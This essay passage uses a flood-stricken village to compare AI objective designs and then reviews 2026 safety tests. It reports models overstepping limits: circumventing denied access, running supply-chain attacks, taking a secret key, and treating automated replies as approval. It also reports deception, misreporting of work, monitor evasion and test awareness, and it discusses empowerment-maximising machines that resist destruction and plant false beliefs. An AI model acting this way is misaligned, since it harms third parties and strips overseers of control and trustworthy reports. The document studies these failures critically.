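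A builder could combine the two measures. The machine would be penalized for anything that reduces what people can attain and for any change, up or down, in its own power. This would allow the rescue while discouraging the machine from hiding its off-switch. But the machine could still lack any care for the villagers, as in the straw dogs objection, and might then leave people trapped, like the agent without empathy in Tong and colleagues' experiment. It would carry out the rescue only if the benefit term rewarded saving lives.

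### Enlarging what people can do

Other researchers train the machine to increase people's *empowerment*, roughly their ability to affect what happens next, which doesn't require it to know what they want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train a language model to help programmers. They used another model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was, then trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

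This is close to the *Daodejing*'s advice to rulers, though the study was small and its task narrow. In the village, the machine would fill in the insurance forms and leave the decision about moving to the villagers. However, the method assumes that people don't need to make predictable choices themselves. The old man has refused to leave every spring, so his next refusal is easy to predict, but it is also the choice that matters most to him.

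Heitzig and Potham go further and try to measure human power directly, developing an approach found in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate C<sub>g</sub>, the chance that the person attains it, with a discount for delay. With the setting they favour, a person's power in bits is

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ C<sub>g</sub><sup>2</sup>

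Someone who is certain to attain any of eight goals they choose has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so two certain goals count for more than four that each have a 50% chance. Since the formula counts goals people *might* have, a machine gains nothing by persuading all three villagers to want the same life, which avoids the problem with mean satisfaction.

They then combine everybody's power so that the weakest count most:

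P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξI</sup>

The number ξ sets how strongly the formula protects them. At ξ = 1, three villagers with 3 bits each have a combined score of about 1.4. If the machine gave two of them 6 bits and left the third with 1, the average would rise from 3 bits to 4.3, but the score would fall to 0.9. A higher ξ protects individuals against larger groups. At ξ = 9, if all 340 villagers start with 1 bit, no gain to the other 339 could make up for taking one person from 1 bit to none.

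### How empowerment licenses intervention

A machine that has to enlarge people's options has a standing reason to interfere. Suppose each villager can attain eight goals with certainty by the river and could attain 64 in the city. A forced move would take away five of the original eight, including living near the graves, but double each villager's power from 3 bits to 6. Relative reachability would penalize the machine for the five losses. The empowerment formula measures only the total, so it gives the machine a reason to move everyone.

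Its defenders can reasonably reply that people who live with a machine that overrides them cannot count on attaining anything it opposes, so their chances of attaining every goal fall. If the villagers' chance of attaining each of the 64 goals fell to about 35 per cent, the city would give them no more power than the river did. The verdict therefore depends on whether the machine correctly predicts how its own use of force will affect people's later freedom.

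The old man is a harder case. His death would end all his future power, and a formula that protects the weakest gives the machine a strong reason to prevent it. The machine would count his wish to die at home as one possible goal among many, so it would probably drag him into the boat, whereas under Huang's rule it would leave him at home.

Heitzig and Potham use small formal models to derive some of the behaviour they expect from the machine, and offer the rest as hypotheses. Much of it is attractive. The machine would remove obstacles, share resources fairly and make binding promises that people could plan around. It would also ask people to confirm orders they might have given by mistake. In one model, where people press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, it asks for one confirmation and then obeys.

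Other predictions are less welcome. The machine would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because that would end its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. For example, it could tell each family that all the others had agreed to work on the levee, so that everybody turns up. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. They are clearly undesirable for the villagers, because a council that cannot dismiss the machine or trust what it says about the neighbours has lost control of the village.

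A more restrained design would use the measure as a limit. Heitzig and Potham mention that builders could give a machine some other task and forbid it to let long-term human power fall. The machine would have a reason to send the boats, but none to move people to the city merely because they could do more there. They warn that such a rule might sometimes be impossible to satisfy. During a flood, for example, every available action might leave people with less power than before.

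The machine's objective must also specify whose power counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes in small simulated grids. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a randomly moving assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids. The assistant had no hostile aim, but the boxes it moved for the user often blocked the bystander.

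### A rule for each role

Confucian role duties suggest a different kind of objective, with a separate rule for each relationship. Each rule must specify whom the machine serves, what it must and must not do, who makes the final decision and when the role ends. On the night of the flood, the machine might hold three roles at once.

| What the rule specifies | Adviser to the council | Rescuer | Neighbour of the town downstream |
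|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The council | Anyone in danger | The people of the town |
| What it must do | Give the forecast and its likely error | Send boats | Warn of any water coming their way |
| What it must not do | Carry out a plan the council has rejected | Take an adult who knowingly refuses | Save the village by drowning the town |
| Who decides | The council | Each adult, but not for a child's life | Both councils together |
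| When it ends | When the council ends its term | When everyone is safe | When the machine no longer affects the river |

These rules are definite enough to test, but they conflict. If the council orders the machine to raise the levee and this would flood the town, the machine should respect the decision as an adviser but refuse as a neighbour. The five classical relationships give ten pairs of roles that might conflict, and which role should take priority may change with the situation. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues give everyday examples of such conflicts, such as a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps taking the meeting rooms other staff need.

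Two roles towards the same person can also conflict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. A servant would obey her now, while a guardian would hold her to the earlier instruction. The villagers could put the machine in the same position if, in a dry year, they ordered it to evacuate them whatever they say on the night. A rule would have to state whether people may bind their future selves, for how long, and how they can take the instruction back.

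Mencius would find a fixed ranking of roles, in which the higher one always wins, too crude. In 4A17 he accepts that ritual forbids a man and woman to touch hands, but says that a man who will not rescue his drowning sister-in-law is a wolf. He calls the exception a matter of discretion. Builders could add that exception to a machine's rules, but discretion is meant to cover cases the rules leave out.

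### Whether an attitude can be put into code

The difficulty with discretion supports a more general objection in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025), which argues that ethical attitudes cannot easily be known or controlled, "much less put into code". On D'Ambrosio's account, every ethical theory sets in advance what counts, and an algorithm does so more rigidly. Even a builder who wants a machine to be honest or humble has to define the virtue mathematically, so the machine can only treat the world as "a complex math problem".

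He finds the deeper reason in the *Daodejing*. According to chapter 2, once everybody knows the good as good, there is already something that is not good. According to chapter 18, people start to talk of humaneness and duty after they have abandoned the great dao, and of filial piety when families are no longer in harmony. If so, writing harmony as an objective is a sign that it is already missing, and the objective will leave out whatever its author did not think to include.

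D'Ambrosio also tells a story about the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made the boy drink more water to earn more sweets. The formulas for the village fail in much the same way. A machine could satisfy everybody by making them alike, avoid side effects by letting people drown, or increase people's options by taking them from their homes. Fixing one formula tends to require adding another number, which somebody has to choose.

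The best reply uses D'Ambrosio's own example. Programs learned to recognise cats once programmers stopped trying to define "cat" and instead gave them huge numbers of labelled pictures. Builders might likewise train a machine to show restraint by giving it many examples of restrained conduct, without defining restraint. The machine would still run on arithmetic, but that does not show which features of a situation it can respond to. Turner and colleagues' random goals are another counterexample, because they produced some caution without anyone coding in values.

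This answers the claim that such attitudes cannot be built, but conduct is harder to label than pictures of cats, which people nearly always agree on. People would disagree about whether the machine should have left the old man in his house, and Confucian and Daoist judges might label the same conduct differently. If the judges preferred answers that sounded humble, the machine could also learn to sound humble without learning restraint.

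D'Ambrosio ends with a suggestion that builders could try to use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to start out uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from their behaviour. D'Ambrosio proposes that they might *remain* uncertain, and help people with their preferences without trying to maximise them. Such a machine would always have a reason to ask before acting. It would still need to be sure of a few things, since in an emergency such as a flood at night, most of the people it ought to ask would be asleep.

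## What tests of present AI systems show

Researchers can use language models to test D'Ambrosio's doubt that anyone can put an attitude into code. Developers already try to give these models a character, either through written principles supplied before each task or by training them on examples of the behavior they want. Researchers can then check whether a model keeps that character when dropping it would make a task easier.

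### Giving a model principles to read

Few researchers, if any, seem to have tested AI systems with Confucian or Daoist principles in particular. The closest experiment draws mainly on Buddhism. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (Laukkonen et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, under seven conditions. In the standard condition, GPT-4o received only the user's request. In another, the request came after an instruction to consider that beliefs are impermanent. This instruction was based on emptiness, the Buddhist idea that nothing has a fixed essence.

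Sprigler writes in *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026) that early evidence suggests prompting models with contemplative principles leads to more cooperation and fewer ethical violations. But Sprigler thinks it is still hard to assess systematically whether these principles help, because new models and benchmarks appear so quickly.

The emptiness prompt resembles the humility that Schwitzgebel wants. A machine willing to revise its opinion of the village would have some reason to listen to the council, though not necessarily to accept the council's refusal. Repeating the experiment with Yan Ying's speech or the *Daodejing* would also require testing a plain request to be considerate. A model that follows instructions will probably sound more cooperative after either prompt, so only the difference between the two results would show whether the classical text had an effect of its own.

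A model can also learn the general skill of applying principles. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained five models to reason about whether their replies fitted a set of principles, then gave them principles that the training had not covered. In paired comparisons of replies, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of the time against models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8 to 86.9 per cent against models that were also told to reflect. The advantage carried over to medical and financial principles. The comparisons measured which reply followed the principles better, so they do not show how often either reply followed them fully.

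A builder could therefore give such a model Li's four conditions of harmony and expect a serious attempt to apply them. But the model would probably apply Bo Le's principles of horse management just as thoroughly, so its character would depend on who wrote the principles.

### What models value and what they do

Models also favor some values over others without being prompted to. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the values of 44 language models with test items based on real exchanges between users and models. The models prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction, and put less weight on tradition, power and achievement.

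A low interest in power fits the Daoist ideal of a ruler, although a Confucian would want more respect for tradition. The other results are harder to interpret. An AI system that values security might move villagers to safety against their will, and one that values self-direction might care about the villagers' independence or its own.

*ABench* (2026) tests values specific to Chinese culture. It used 2,895 handwritten items, covering 158 subcategories of value, to test 16 widely used models with prompts designed to lead them astray. It found significant gaps. It also notes that models facing a skilful user often put following instructions ahead of their safety limits. The scores measure Chinese values in general rather than harmony specifically, and even a harmony score would depend on the judge. For example, a judge who mistook smooth agreement for harmony would rate Ju, the minister who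 echoed his duke, above Yan Ying.

Questionnaires may reveal little about how models behave. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models state with the dialogue and reasoning they produce, mainly using GPT-4o. A smaller version of GPT-4o stated its values consistently 92 per cent of the time when researchers reworded the question, but the paper's subtitle, *When Reasoning Fails to Align Values and Actions*, suggests that models don't always act on the values they state. Testing a model's restraint therefore requires observing its behaviour, even if its answers about restraint are consistent.

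### Characters written by the laboratories

The leading laboratories now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the character the company wants and why, with only a few absolute rules. It asks Claude, for now, to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model it released that September, describes teaching the Model Spec by having the model work through many varied examples of how the principles apply. OpenAI hopes this will develop judgement that carries over to new situations. This method, which also worked for recognising cats, is closer to a Confucian education than a formula would be.

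It is easy to teach AI models a strict order of rank. OpenAI wants its models to follow a developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them. In tests where users tried to override higher-ranking instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of the time. Restraint is harder to teach, because it also requires respecting limits that nobody has stated.

OpenAI tested whether models would overstep a boundary when doing so would help them finish a task. It compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and turned off their usual external safeguards.

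| Situation | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked an action as unsafe | Retrying the action or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| An office system denies access | Looking for another way to do what it forbids | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard security exercise has a tempting target outside the task | Mounting a substantial attack on that target | 55.4% | 0% |
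| A message board urges misconduct | Following its instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks contain traps but also have a safe solution | Causing any of several kinds of harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training. The results are the best evidence so far that training can instil something like restraint. The 19 per cent in the second row is still high, although the stakes in that test were mostly low.

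For the office tasks, OpenAI also gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. This cut Sol's failure rate from 18.8 to 8 per cent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3 per cent. With the policy, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of the relevant tests.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had another model look for misconduct. The review found 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without clear permission. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not plainly forbidden is allowed. The sage in chapter 64 of the *Daodejing*, who does not dare to act, makes the opposite assumption.

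### Staying within the task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a much worse result. It gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. The internet was simulated, so Astra could not harm anyone. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

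Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

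Astra was more restrained than Sol in OpenAI's tests but completed attacks more than four times as often in AISI's. Greater skill may explain part of the difference, since an older model might try an attack and fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, whether or not it completed the attacks.

In figures that OpenAI published before AISI's report, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12 per cent is well below AISI's 29.2 per cent, perhaps because AISI later ran or counted the tests differently. A builder can take the improvement as a reason to write limits down. But nobody could list every action by a superintelligence that would wrong the villagers, so it would have to respect limits that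 nobody had thought of.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A village machine could likewise send its plan to an empty office, receive an automatic acknowledgement and record that the council had agreed, although no mutual adjustment had taken place.

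Eastern Eye adds that Astra sometimes recognised that an action was outside its task but took it anyway, because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Models from other laboratories have also crossed such lines. Simon Willison's weblog quotes an AISI report on security tests of July 2026, which found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to help. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It is uncertain how far the model realised that it was dealing with real people. Help Net Security describes two other incidents from that summer. In one, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations after somebody left a test environment connected to the internet. In the other, OpenAI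 agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of good character did not reliably keep their models within their tasks.

### A model held back, and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

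The cause may partly be that customers want models that finish their tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. A builder who sets the weight on a side-effect penalty faces a similar choice. A deliberate restriction and a technical fault can both block a task, and a model rewarded for persistence may learn to treat them alike.

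Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and then use training that rewards the right behaviour. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, and had first cut off their internet access. Cutting off access makes it harder for the models to overstep their limits, but does not show that they have become less likely to try.

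Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a serious fault under the Confucian model of harmony, since a machine that left the weak section out of its report on a new levee would fail in the good minister's main duty. GPT-6 Astra had improved on honest reporting, but in coding tests designed to tempt a model into false claims, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. The fault's return in a later version suggests that builders cannot assume a trait will pass from one model to the next and have to test for it every time.

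### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included the results in its report on Astra. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo thinks Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence about its alignment either way. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding even more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra.

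The more often a machine recognises tests, the less its passes show about its sincerity. Suppose a machine is as insincere as Gou Jian, and passes every test it recognises and half of the others. If it recognises half of all tests, it passes three in four, and its chance of passing ten in a row is about 6 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, that chance rises to about 78 per cent. If it recognises every test, no number of passes can distinguish it from a sincerely restrained machine. Apollo's figure counts only the awareness that Astra put into words, so the true rate may be higher.

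A model that knows it is being tested can also look worse than it is. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were simulated, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But OpenAI notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task. A machine that made this mistake about the villagers would be no safer for them than one that did not care about them.

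Researchers can partly correct for models' awareness of being tested. When OpenAI excluded every replayed coding task in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious cases than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the tests, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitoring systems when researchers told it to. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests. A model that can choose what its reasoning reveals can more easily hide a lack of restraint.

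### From supervised models to a superintelligence

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm those models' welfare, it falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. Explaining the harm seems to have made a difference. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping for a considerate machine, though it does not prove that Astra cared.

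An AI system that passes every test may still fail in use. If it has no failures in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 20,000 trials that limit is 0.015 per cent, so the system could still fail about 150 times in a million similar decisions. This estimate applies only if the later decisions resemble the trials.

These tests do not show how a superintelligence would treat people who could not overrule it. In all of them, people could stop the model, retrain it or refuse to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Harmony and restraint matter most when the machine holds power over people, and researchers can give a model that power only in a simulation, which it may recognise as one. AISI based its test on incidents that had already happened, and it says that finding failures no earlier model has shown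 is still an unsolved problem. A machine might fail in a new way when it first discovered that nobody could overrule it.
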